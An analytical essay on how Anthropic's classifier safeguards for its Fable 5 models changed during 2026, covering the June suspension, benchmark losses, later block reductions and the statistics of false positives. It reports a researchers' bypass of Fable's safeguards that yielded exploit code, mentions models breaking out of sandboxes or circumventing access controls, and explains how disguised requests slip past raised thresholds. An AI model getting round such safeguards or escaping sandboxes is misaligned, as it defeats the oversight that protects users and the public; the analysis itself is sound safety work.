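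Mowshowitz thought the change was justified even if the visible safeguard triggered ten times as often. He reasoned that if a hidden safeguard affected 0.03% of requests but made people suspicious of 3%, it would do more harm than a visible fallback on 0.3%. His numbers are only illustrations, but the argument is convincing, because a hidden safeguard gives everyone who works on AI a reason to distrust every disappointing answer they get, whereas a visible false positive only makes that one answer worse.

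### The suspension and the July classifier

On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

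Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only bypassed blocks in the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless. Even so, it worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to stop the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

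Anthropic said the new classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic also admitted the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. People hunting for vulnerabilities and people fixing ordinary bugs both read code to find where it goes wrong, so a classifier that catches more of the first group will tend to catch more of the second.

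If Anthropic was right about the technique, the new classifier probably prevented little direct harm, because an attacker could have got the same help from a weaker model. There were still reasons to train it, since a method that gets slightly past the safeguards might give attackers a starting point for something worse, and Fable was unavailable to everyone until the government lifted the controls. Anthropic has not said whether the government made the new classifier a condition of lifting them.

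### What it cost programmers

Mercor, a company that hires experts to help train and test AI models, ran Fable 5 on its benchmarks in June and again after the model's return. According to Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, in the second run Fable solved 54.8% of the tasks in APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, on the first attempt, roughly 10 points lower than in June.

APEX-SWE has two parts, and nearly all of the loss came from one of them.

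| Test | June | After the return | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

In the Observability tasks, the model has to diagnose a software fault from the kind of records a running system produces. This is debugging, which Anthropic had said the new classifier would disrupt. Fable's score on APEX-Agents, which covers professional services work, hardly changed. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) had given a slightly higher June score, 45.0%, but with a margin of error of 4.1 points, so even that figure would not indicate a real decline.

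Mercor attributes the drop in coding to the new classifier. The pattern fits, but the classifier would have had to interrupt many tasks to lower Fable's Observability score by 19 points. Fable led Opus by 26 points on Observability in June, so if Opus had taken over the interrupted tasks and done as well as it usually does, it would have needed to take over about three quarters of all the tasks. If blocked tasks failed instead, blocking about 28% would have been enough. Mercor does not report how many tasks triggered a block, so the size of the effect on ordinary debugging is uncertain.

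Fable still led APEX-SWE after the change, but its lead over Opus fell from about 20 points to 9.5. Programmers paid more for Fable than for Opus, and now got about half as much extra performance on this test as before.

BridgeBench, another coding benchmark, showed a much larger fall, from 86.2 to 25.9. Blocked tasks could have caused this fall, so it doesn't show that Fable lost most of its ability to program. If Opus answered the blocked tasks and Fable did as well as before on the rest, the score could have dropped to 25.9 only if Opus scored no higher than that on the tasks it took over. If the benchmark scored blocked tasks as zero, blocks on about 70% of tasks would produce the same fall. Scoring blocked questions as zero was the only reason Vals AI's two scores on GPQA Diamond differed by 38 points.

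## What changed between June and November 2026?

Anthropic reported that biology blocks fell sharply in August, cybersecurity blocks in September, and both in November. It could have narrowed what the classifiers block, made them more accurate so that they stop flagging repairs as attacks, or both. Only the first change helps attackers, because they can use the new permissions too. Anthropic did both in August and September, but what it did in November is less clear.

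| Release | Reported reduction | Change in the rules | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 update, 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Permission for more health, clinical and educational questions | Better separation of harmless requests from dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1, 1 September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks per Claude Code session | Permission to search source code for flaws | Fewer blocks on defensive coding |
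| Fable 5.2, 9 November | About 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks | Unclear | Unclear |

### August: new rules for biology

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The August update narrowed the block, and Anthropic said that in its own testing across its products, biology fallbacks, in which Fable hands a request to Opus, fell by about 85%.

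The work took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it would still "generally trigger", though not necessarily every time, on harmful requests and dual-use research.

Under the new rules, Fable can help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology. That should include the exam question about giraffes and natural selection that the classifiers blocked in the anonymous test. Doctors and nurses can also get more help with clinical tasks.

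Research in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed restricted. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so people in those fields gained little from the update.

Anthropic kept these restrictions because its tests suggested that Fable could give someone developing a biological weapon help they couldn't find elsewhere. It cited the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. Scientists in such a program would know how to make their work look like ordinary research, but would have much more trouble disguising it as a question about a blood test.

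Both the rules and the classifier's accuracy changed in August, but the rules probably account for more of the 85% drop in blocks. The original classifier blocked nearly all biology requests, as Anthropic intended, and a more accurate classifier with the same aim would have blocked about as many. Blocks could fall this far only after Anthropic decided that Fable should answer most of those requests. Accuracy then limited how many requests Anthropic could allow, because a classifier that can't distinguish homework about viruses from a plan for an experiment has to block both.

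Anthropic repeated the 85% figure when it released Fable 5.1 in September, this time for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported it as 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions. This was very probably the same reduction as in August, not a second one, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

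The August and September descriptions differ, though, because the August figure covers all biology fallbacks, including those for research that Anthropic wants to block. If 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks came from elementary questions and 200 from research, an 85% cut in the elementary ones alone would remove 680, or only 68% of the total. Both descriptions can be right if elementary questions caused nearly all the fallbacks, or if research fallbacks fell by a similar proportion.

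Elementary questions may well have caused nearly all of the blocks, since far more people ask about symptoms than about viral proteins. If so, students and patients would have got most of the benefit under either description.

### September: permission to search source code

Anthropic turned to cybersecurity with Fable 5.1. When it published its rules for Fable 5, it had invited criticism of where it drew the line between permitted and prohibited security work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the new version partly as a response to customers' complaints about safeguards.

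The complaints had begun to threaten Anthropic's business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1. A session might be an afternoon's work on one program.

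Part of the reduction came from a new permission. In June, The Hacker News (2026) had described the cybersecurity classifier as covering offensive work broadly, including scouting a target and moving between computers inside a network. Under Anthropic's later rules, the classifiers still blocked many searches for software flaws, even flaws that were easy to find. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic allowed everyone to search source code for flaws, as it already did with Opus 5. A developer could now paste in the code for a login page and ask whether an attacker could get around the login.

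The developer could also ask Fable to repair any flaw it found, but not to write a working exploit to show how serious the flaw was. Penetration testing and searches of compiled programs also stayed restricted. In Anthropic's tests of offensive ability, the classifiers triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over after a cybersecurity block.

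To check the new permission, Anthropic sampled real requests for vulnerability searches and had a language model grade them. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the defensive searches than Fable 5, and about as few as Opus 5 at its launch. This result mainly confirms that the new rule took effect. Anthropic had just changed the classifier to allow these searches, so it should have blocked fewer of them even if it was no better at distinguishing attackers from defenders.

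Defensive coding is a better test of accuracy because Anthropic always meant Fable to help with it. It includes writing secure code, fixing known flaws and responding to a break-in. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but still more than the classifiers on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model.

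The sessions came from people using Opus, who may give it shorter or easier jobs than people give Fable. The language model may also have misjudged some sessions. Neither problem would easily explain the difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, because Anthropic compared them on the same kind of work. But Fable users can't use the test to predict how often they will be blocked.

Anthropic said that its revised rules had helped to reduce these mistakes. This makes sense, because looking for flaws and fixing them are hard to tell apart. While Anthropic restricted searches for flaws, the classifier had to distinguish the two. Once Anthropic allowed both, confusing them no longer caused a block. The classifier still had to detect exploit writing, but that looks much less like ordinary programming.

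It is hard to say how much of the 60% came from the new permission and how much from fewer mistaken blocks. Most people use Claude Code to write and repair software rather than to audit its security, so fewer mistaken blocks in ordinary coding could account for the larger share.

Some of the reduction may also have just offset the extra blocks caused by the stricter classifier Anthropic introduced in July. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Anthropic expected Fable 5.1 to have significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, before that classifier existed.

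Anthropic could have gone further, but it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to exploit flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser with some defenses removed. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1, wrote a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. An attack that the safeguards miss could therefore do more harm with Fable than with Opus, which is a good reason to accept more false positives.

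### November: a drop with no confirmed cause

Pogorelec reports how far blocks fell with Fable 5.2 but not what Anthropic changed. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain the drop either. It describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as strong and mentions that the company recently expanded its verification programs. Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences from earlier releases in the system card's section on training, but that section covers only the language model. The classifiers are separate systems, and Anthropic could have retrained them without changing anything in that section.

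A large change in the rules seems unlikely. Pogorelec lists penetration testing, exploit generation and most biology research among the tasks that Fable 5.2's classifiers still block, and these were also the main restrictions in September. But a smaller rule change is quite possible. The permission to search source code contributed to a 60% fall in cybersecurity blocks, even though exploits and penetration testing remained banned. Another similar exception could have had a large effect without changing a short list like Pogorelec's.

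More accurate classifiers are probably the simplest explanation. There was room for improvement in both biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic said in August that the biology classifier would inevitably keep blocking some very low-risk requests, and in September that it was still working on the cybersecurity classifiers' false positives.

The new model also gave Anthropic a chance to make changes. The cybersecurity screen's probe reads the model's activations. A probe trained on one model may not work on another, because the same activation pattern can mean something different. Anthropic probably had to retrain or at least retest the probe for Fable 5.2, and could have made it more accurate at the same time.

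Fable's behavior might have contributed too, because the classifiers check the model's actions as well as the user's requests. If a programmer asks Fable to find out why a program can't open a file, and Fable tries to get around the computer's access controls, that could trigger a block even though the request was harmless. Pogorelec's headline describes Mythos 5.2 as less prone to breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. If Fable 5.2 also tries to get around restrictions less often during ordinary work, an unchanged classifier would block it less often.

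Anthropic's reason for loosening the safeguards is unlikely to be that the model had become less dangerous. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities as Mythos 5.1 when Mozilla used it to scan Firefox. Mowshowitz quotes a biology exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in which 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

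Anthropic still judged the model to be below its higher threshold for biological risk, and Mowshowitz agreed. But greater ability was Anthropic's reason for choosing a wider safety margin in September, and the same reasoning would have favored caution in November. A deliberate loosening is therefore less likely, but still possible, since Anthropic also had customers who wanted fewer blocks.

### How the verification programs could lower the count

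Blocks on Fable could also fall because the users most likely to trigger them switched to other models. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The Cyber Verification Program does much the same for security work.

At the start of September, the life sciences program already offered Mythos 5.1, but the cybersecurity program did not. For security work that Fable would block, Anthropic recommended using Opus 5 through the cybersecurity program. By November, organizations could apply for Mythos through either program, so a penetration tester whose work Fable blocked could apply to use the same model with fewer restrictions.

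Suppose Fable's classifiers blocked 1,000 cybersecurity requests a week, 600 from security professionals and 400 from other programmers. If the professionals who made half of those 600 requests moved to Mythos, the total would fall by 30%, to 700. The classifiers would be unchanged, and a programmer who stayed with Fable would be blocked just as often.

The programs are unlikely to explain the whole drop by drawing users away from Fable. People responsible for 60% of all cybersecurity blocks would have had to leave in the ten weeks between the two releases. That is possible, since one penetration tester using Fable all day could trigger more blocks than hundreds of ordinary users. But such people already had good reason to avoid Fable. Anyone who had followed Anthropic's advice to use Opus 5 for security work was no longer adding to Fable's block count, so their move to Mythos would not have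 reduced it.

Cybersecurity blocks fell by more than biology blocks, which fits this explanation because only the cybersecurity program gained access to Mythos between the releases. The difference also fits an improvement in accuracy. Anthropic had already removed many of the unnecessary biology blocks in August, so a larger share of the remaining ones were probably intentional, and even a much better classifier would have had fewer mistakes to correct.

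Claude Security, the code-scanning product for Enterprise customers, could also have taken some work from Fable. But it already ran on Mythos 5.1 in September, so it could explain a later drop only if customers began using it more.

The programs may therefore have affected the result, but their effect has not been measured. If Anthropic ran both versions of the safeguards on the same requests, the departure of some users would not have affected the result.

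### Combining the reductions

Anthropic reported a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks in September and another of about 60% in November. The second reduction applies only to the blocks that were left after the first, so the share remaining would be:

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Of every 100 original blocks, 40 would remain after September and 16 after November. That is a total reduction of 84%.

This calculation is only a rough estimate because the two figures cover different products. The September figure is for Claude Code, while the November figure combines Claude Code, claude.ai and Cowork. If half of all cybersecurity blocks on Fable 5.1 happened in Claude Code, the November reduction could have been 40% there and 80% elsewhere, which averages 60%. Then 24 of the original 100 blocks in Claude Code would remain, not 16. With those two reductions swapped, 8 would remain.

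The units may also differ. The September figure counts interventions per session, and a session can contain any number of requests. Suppose 1 request in 50 is blocked on one version of Fable and 1 in 100 on a newer version. If people trust the newer version with longer jobs and make 100 requests per session instead of 50, they will still see one block per session on average, even though the rate per request has halved.

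Rounding adds some uncertainty too. About 20% of the original blocks would remain if both reductions were really 55%, and about 12% if both were 65%. Axios also reported that "some users" could see the September reduction, so it may not describe the average user.

The same calculation for biology gives 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9% of the original blocks. This is correct only if the 85% reduction in August applied to all biology fallbacks. If it applied only to elementary questions, and these made up 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks, 120 of them would remain after August, along with all 200 from research. A further 40% cut would reduce those 320 to 192, or about 19% of the original blocks.

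## What does the 55% figure measure?

The 55% figure is the drop in how often the classifiers stopped Fable from answering, measured between two versions. Pogorelec names the products in which Anthropic recorded the drop but does not give the starting rate, the dates or the number of requests, or say whether both versions handled the same requests. Blocks probably became much rarer, since a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. It is far less certain how much difference a particular user would notice.

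### Counting requests or counting sessions

Anthropic's block figures have used different units. The June figure counted sessions, the one Axios reported in September counted interventions per session, and the November figure appears to count individual blocks. If so, someone who gets blocked, rewords the question and gets blocked again adds two to the November total.

Repeated attempts can make the drop in blocks larger than the drop in interrupted tasks. Suppose 100 tasks a day run into the classifiers on Fable 5.1, and each produces three blocks because people keep rewording their requests. On Fable 5.2, 90 tasks run into the classifiers, but rewording works sooner, so each produces 1.5 blocks on average. Total blocks fall from 300 to 135, or 55%, while interrupted tasks fall by only 10%.

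A count of blocks can also miss an improvement. After a block on claude.ai, Opus answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. For example, if Fable 5.1's classifiers would flag the second and eighth requests in a conversation of ten, they record only one block, because Opus has taken over before the eighth. If Fable 5.2's classifiers flag only the eighth, they also record one block, but Fable has answered seven requests instead of one. For a paying customer, the share of answers that Fable writes would be more useful than the count of blocks.

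### Did both versions get the same requests?

Pogorelec's article appeared the day after the release, so nearly all of the testing must have happened before Fable 5.2 was generally available. Anthropic says that in prerelease testing the model helped the company's engineers with large software migrations. If much of the test traffic came from people like them, it would have included more programming, and fewer questions about symptoms, than Fable normally gets.

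A difference in the mix of work can lower the block rate even if the classifiers stay the same. Suppose they block 2% of requests in Claude Code and 0.2% elsewhere, for both versions. If half of Fable 5.1's requests come from Claude Code, its overall block rate is 1.1%. If only 15% of Fable 5.2's requests do, its overall rate is 0.47%, which is 57% lower. Anthropic would surely have noticed a shift that large, but a shift from 50% to 40% would be easier to miss and would lower the rate by 16%.

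Anthropic could avoid this problem by randomly assigning users to either version over the same period, so that both groups brought similar work. Alternatively, it could replay stored conversations through both sets of classifiers, which would make the requests identical. But only a live test of both models would capture any effect of Fable's own behavior on the number of blocks.

Users' habits may also have changed since the release. Anthropic cut the price to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and reports that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Some customers will give the model more work as a result, which could offset part of the drop in blocks they see.

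### How much of the drop was in cybersecurity?

The three published percentages are enough to estimate how Fable 5.1's blocks divided between cybersecurity and biology. If *w* is the share in cybersecurity and all the rest were in biology, then:

0.60*w* + 0.40(1 − *w*) = 0.55

0.20*w* = 0.15

*w* = 0.75

Of every 100 blocks on Fable 5.1, 75 were in cybersecurity and 25 in biology. On the same traffic, Fable 5.2 would have 30 blocks in cybersecurity and 15 in biology. Cybersecurity accounts for 45 of the 55 eliminated blocks, and biology's share of blocks rises from a quarter to a third.

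This estimate is sensitive to rounding. If Anthropic rounded each percentage to the nearest whole number, cybersecurity's share was between 70% and 80%. If it rounded to the nearest five, the range is much wider. The lowest possible share comes from a total fall of 52.5%, with falls of 62.5% in cybersecurity and 42.5% in biology:

*w* = (52.5 − 42.5) / (62.5 − 42.5) = 0.50

At the other extreme, the total and cybersecurity figures could both be about 57.5%, in which case practically every block was in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity's share of blocks could therefore be anywhere from half to all. Even at the low end, about 60% of the eliminated blocks were in cybersecurity.

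The equation also leaves out Fable's other classifiers, such as those for distillation and frontier AI development. If they caused 5% of Fable 5.1's blocks and the number of those blocks didn't change, cybersecurity's share would have to be 85% and biology's 10% to produce the same 55% drop. If the published percentages are exact, these other classifiers can't have caused more than about 8% of Fable 5.1's blocks unless their blocks fell too. Otherwise, the total could not have fallen by 55%, even if all the remaining blocks were in cybersecurity.

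### A fall from what?

How much a 55% fall changes a user's day depends on the starting rate. The starting rates in this table are illustrative, not estimates for Fable.

| Starting block rate | Rate after a 55% fall | Blocks avoided per 10,000 requests | Average requests per block, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.25% | 275 | 20 → 44 |
| 0.5% | 0.225% | 27.5 | 200 → 444 |
| 0.05% | 0.0225% | 2.75 | 2,000 → 4,444 |

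Someone who sends 40 requests a day would go from two blocks a day to about one at the highest of these rates, and would notice the change almost immediately. At the lowest rate, they would go from one block every 50 days to one every 111 days, and might not notice.

Anthropic did give an overall rate at the June launch, less than 5% of sessions. Combining that with the later reductions gives a very rough idea of the rate in November. Let *b* and *c* be the percentages of sessions with biology and cybersecurity blocks in June, and assume that they added up to the full 5%. Biology blocks then fell by 85% and cybersecurity blocks by 60%, leaving 0.15*b* and 0.40*c*. If three quarters of the remaining blocks were in cybersecurity, then:

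*b* + *c* = 5

0.40*c* = 3 × 0.15*b*

The solution is *b* ≈ 2.35 and *c* ≈ 2.65. Fable 5.1 would then have blocked something in about 1.4% of sessions, and Fable 5.2 in about 0.6%, or one session in 160.

The real rates could be lower, because 5% was an upper limit, or higher, because July's stricter classifier added blocks. The calculation assumes that no session has more than one block and ignores differences between products. It suggests that 5% is far too high a starting rate for Fable 5.1, but it is too crude to predict how often any one user would be blocked.

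The precision of the 55% figure also depends on how many blocks the test recorded. If Fable 5.1 had 100 blocks and Fable 5.2 had 45 on the same amount of traffic, the 95% confidence interval for the fall would run from roughly 36% to 68%. With 10,000 and 4,500 blocks, it would run from 53% to 57%. Both intervals assume that blocks are independent, but one user can trigger several in a short time, so the true uncertainty is greater. Anthropic has enough users to collect thousands of blocks quickly, but a small group of early testers might have produced very few in biology.

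### Fewer blocks or fewer mistakes?

In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards had 60% fewer false positives than before. Axios instead described a 60% fall in interventions for the same release. Anthropic's November claim, unlike its September one, covers correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. If 80% of cybersecurity blocks were mistakes and the correct ones stayed, removing 60% of the mistakes would reduce all cybersecurity blocks by only 48%. The combined reduction since June would then be about 79%, not the 84% that results from treating both 60% figures as falls in total blocks.

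The September figure also seems to use the broader of Anthropic's two definitions of a false positive, because it includes blocked searches of source code, which the classifier was meant to block until then.

For November, the fall in mistakes could be larger or smaller than 55%. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 blocks on Fable 5.1 were mistakes. If all 550 eliminated blocks came from those 700, mistakes fell by 79%. If the eliminated blocks were a random selection, mistakes and correct blocks both fell by 55%. The total number of blocks falls by 55% in either case, so a count of blocks also can't show how well the safeguards protect against misuse.

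Calculating a false-positive rate requires the number of permitted requests as well as the number blocked by mistake. The rate can be low even when a large share of blocks are mistakes. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, the classifier had a false-positive rate of only 1%, but 99 of its 189 blocks were mistakes. A developer could reasonably call that classifier accurate, even though slightly more than half of the requests it blocked were permitted.

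### Measuring mistakes directly

One way to measure mistaken blocks is to send the system requests already labelled as harmless and count how many it blocks. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 harmful ones for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has 80,000 prompts produced with language models. FORTRESS (Scale AI, 2025) is closer to Fable's situation. It has 500 expert-written harmful prompts on subjects including biological weapons and terrorism, each with a harmless counterpart, so a system that blocks everything or allows everything will do badly on one half of the test.

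Researchers designed these collections mainly to test whether models refuse, but the same prompts can test classifiers. Both versions of Fable would get identical requests, and researchers could use the labels to calculate a false-positive rate. Ordinary benchmarks could also provide a simple comparison. The 8% fallback rate in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* came from ten tests that Artificial Analysis ran on Fable 5 before its launch. Researchers could run those tests on Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 and count the fallbacks. Comparing scores alone wouldn't be enough, because Artificial Analysis included Opus's answers in them.

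The short prompts in a fixed set can't reproduce a long coding session full of files and search results, and small sets measure low rates poorly. If none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts triggered a block, the true block rate for similar prompts could still be as high as 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the block rate from 5% to 2.25%, a tester would need about 720 random requests for each version. Detecting a fall from 0.5% to 0.225% would take about 7,500 for each.

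Anthropic can better estimate how often blocks are mistaken in real use by taking a random sample of actual blocks and having people or a language model judge each one. If reviewers found that 300 of 400 sampled blocks were mistakes, about 75% of all blocks would be mistakes, give or take four percentage points. If the classifiers had blocked 5,000 of a million requests, about 3,750 of those blocks would be mistakes, for a false-positive rate of just under 0.4%. Doing this for both versions would be the most useful addition to the 55% figure, because it would give an estimate of how much mistaken blocks fell.

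Reviewers would still have the same problem as the classifier, since a consultant and a criminal can send the same text. Their sample would also have gaps, because Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention, and reviewers can't read conversations the company hasn't kept. Businesses that insist on zero retention may well do more sensitive work than the average user.

Appeals from users could help with both problems, because the person appealing knows what the request was for and can choose to share it. Complaints can also expose failures that nobody would think to test, such as the block in June on editing a security architect's résumé. But appeals are a poor way to estimate a rate. Many people who get an acceptable answer from Opus will carry on without complaining, and attackers can appeal too. A drop in complaints might mean fewer mistakes, or it might mean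 that users had given up reporting them.

### When the model itself declines

Anthropic tests separately for harmless requests that the model declines in its own words. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported very low rates of refusal on harmless prompts. Its standard safety tests of the next version, Mythos 5.1, covered usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. In those tests, the model rarely declined harmless requests about sensitive topics.

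In the same tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. A model that rarely declines requests will do well on harmless prompts regardless of its judgment, so the results for harmless and harmful requests need to be read together. On claude.ai, the safety instructions that Anthropic gives the model before a conversation improved its handling of harmful requests.

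In its evaluations, the system card treats Mythos 5.1 as the model without safeguards, so these results measure the model's own decisions, not Fable's classifiers. Fable 5.1 is the same model and probably declines harmless requests just as rarely, but that would not have helped a user whose request the classifiers blocked.

The model's own refusals can still affect the number of blocks, because the classifiers check its answers. If someone asks a borderline question about malware and Fable 5.1 begins a detailed reply, the classifiers may block it and send the question to Opus. If Fable 5.2 declines at once, there may be nothing to block. The number of blocks falls by one, but the user is worse off because a model refusal doesn't send the question to Opus. To rule this out as a cause of the 55% drop, Anthropic would need to count blocks and model refusals together for both models on the same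 harmless requests.

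## Can blocks fall by half without weaker protection?

Blocks can fall by half without weakening protection if most of them were mistakes. When prohibited requests are rare, even an accurate classifier makes more mistaken blocks than correct ones, so a developer can remove half of all blocks and still stop every prohibited request it stopped before. For the same reason, protection can get much worse while the number of blocks hardly changes.

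### The arithmetic of blocks

The number of blocks depends on the traffic and on the classifier's two rates:

blocks = *N* × [*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate]

Here *N* is the number of requests and *p* is the share that are prohibited, meaning the developer wants the classifier to block them. The term with the detection rate is the number of correct blocks, and the term with the false-positive rate is the number of mistaken ones.

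In an invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are prohibited. The classifier blocks 99% of the prohibited requests and 1% of the permitted ones. It therefore blocks 99 requests correctly and 9,999 by mistake, for a total of 10,098.

A 55% fall would leave about 4,544 blocks. If 4,445 of those were mistaken, a false-positive rate of about 0.44%, the classifier would still be making all 99 correct blocks, and protection would be as good as before.

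If the detection rate falls to 50% while the false-positive rate stays at 1%, the classifier misses half of the prohibited requests instead of one in a hundred, but the total falls by only 49 blocks, or about 0.5%. Nobody would notice this drop in usage records, because a count of this size typically varies by about 100 by chance.

Both changes could also happen together, with a detection rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.449%, and the total would again be about 4,544. To tell this classifier apart from the one that kept all its correct blocks, someone would have to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.449% from one of 0.445%.

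A block count limits how high the false-positive rate can be. A classifier that blocks 4,544 of a million requests can't have blocked more than 4,544 harmless ones. But the count sets no useful minimum for the detection rate, which could be zero if every blocked request was harmless.

### How many blocks have to be mistakes?

The example assumes that only one request in 10,000 is prohibited. The share could be higher for Fable, because its classifiers are meant to block all penetration testing and most biology research, including legitimate work. If more requests are prohibited, it is harder to cut blocks by 55% without losing correct ones. This table keeps the starting rates of 99% and 1%.

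| Prohibited requests per million | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Total after a 55% fall | False-positive rate needed to keep all correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 4,544 | 0.44% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 9,950 | 6,705 | 0.18% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 8,910 | Impossible |

With 10,000 prohibited requests, the classifier used to block 9,900 of them, but it would now make only 8,910 blocks in total. Even if all of those blocks were correct, it would have to let through 990 prohibited requests that it previously caught.

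If the rules and the traffic stay the same, blocks can fall by 55% without any loss of correct blocks only if at least 55% of the original blocks were mistakes. By the same reasoning and the figures Pogorelec reports, at least 60% of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks and at least 40% of its biology blocks would have to have been mistakes, including blocks on harmless requests in the safety margin.

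That is easy to believe for cybersecurity, since far more people write and repair ordinary software than write exploits. It is less certain for biology, because the August update had already removed many of the mistakes and Fable was still designed to turn away researchers. But the required share is also lower for biology, and students and patients probably ask many more biology questions than researchers do.

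### A higher threshold or a better classifier

A developer can reduce blocks by raising the score at which the classifier triggers. This takes little work, but it lets through more prohibited requests as well as more harmless ones.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The graph has the false-positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side, and each point on the curve is one possible threshold. At the bottom left, the threshold is so high that the classifier blocks nothing. As the threshold falls, a good classifier's curve climbs steeply, because the highest-scoring requests are mostly prohibited. Then it flattens, because catching the last few difficult cases means blocking many harmless requests. It ends at the top right, where the classifier blocks everything.

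Raising the threshold moves the classifier down and to the left along its curve. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's June launch announcement, describes the safeguards as tuned conservatively, which corresponds to a point further to the right.

Raising the threshold reduces detection by an amount that depends on how far apart the scores of permitted and prohibited requests are. In a simple model, the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width. If a developer raises the threshold enough to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.44%, detection in this model changes as follows.

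| Type of prohibited request | Detection rate before | Detection rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded | 99% | 98% |
| Lightly disguised | 90% | 84% |
| Heavily disguised | 50% | 39% |

The classifier misses twice as many plainly worded requests, but the loss still looks trivial. The loss is larger for disguised requests because their scores are closer to the threshold. Someone sending lightly disguised requests would need about six attempts on average to get one through, instead of ten. Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but a higher threshold will generally help people who disguise their requests more than people who don't.

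A more accurate classifier has a higher curve, so it can block fewer harmless requests while missing the same number of prohibited ones, or fewer. Even a modest improvement in a classifier can greatly reduce blocks. In the bell-curve model, moving the average scores of permitted and plainly worded prohibited requests about 6% further apart would lower the false-positive rate to 0.44% and keep detection at 99%.

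Greater accuracy on ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee greater robustness. A classifier trained on thousands of harmless debugging sessions may get much better at recognizing debugging without improving at recognizing an attack disguised as debugging. It could even get worse at catching such attacks if the training teaches it to treat anything that looks like debugging as safe.

More training can't help when a defender and an attacker would send identical text. To block less of the defender's work, a developer has to change the rules or find out more about who is asking.

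### Narrower rules and different traffic

Changing the rules to allow more requests reduces *p*, the share of requests that count as prohibited. In another invented example, 5,000 of a million requests are prohibited: 4,000 searches for flaws in source code and 1,000 requests for exploits. The classifier blocks 99% of prohibited requests and 1% of permitted ones, which makes 14,900 blocks. The developer then decides to allow the searches and retrains the classifier to treat them like other permitted requests. Blocks fall by 26%, to 10,980, while both rates stay the same.

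The classifier is as accurate as before, but attackers can now get help searching for flaws. A test that covers only the requests that are still prohibited won't detect this loss of protection. How much the loss matters depends on what attackers gain, which may be little if weaker models can find the same flaws.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, described the August change as a relaxation, while Anthropic described it as a way to reduce false positives. Both descriptions are accurate because the rules and the classifier's accuracy changed together.

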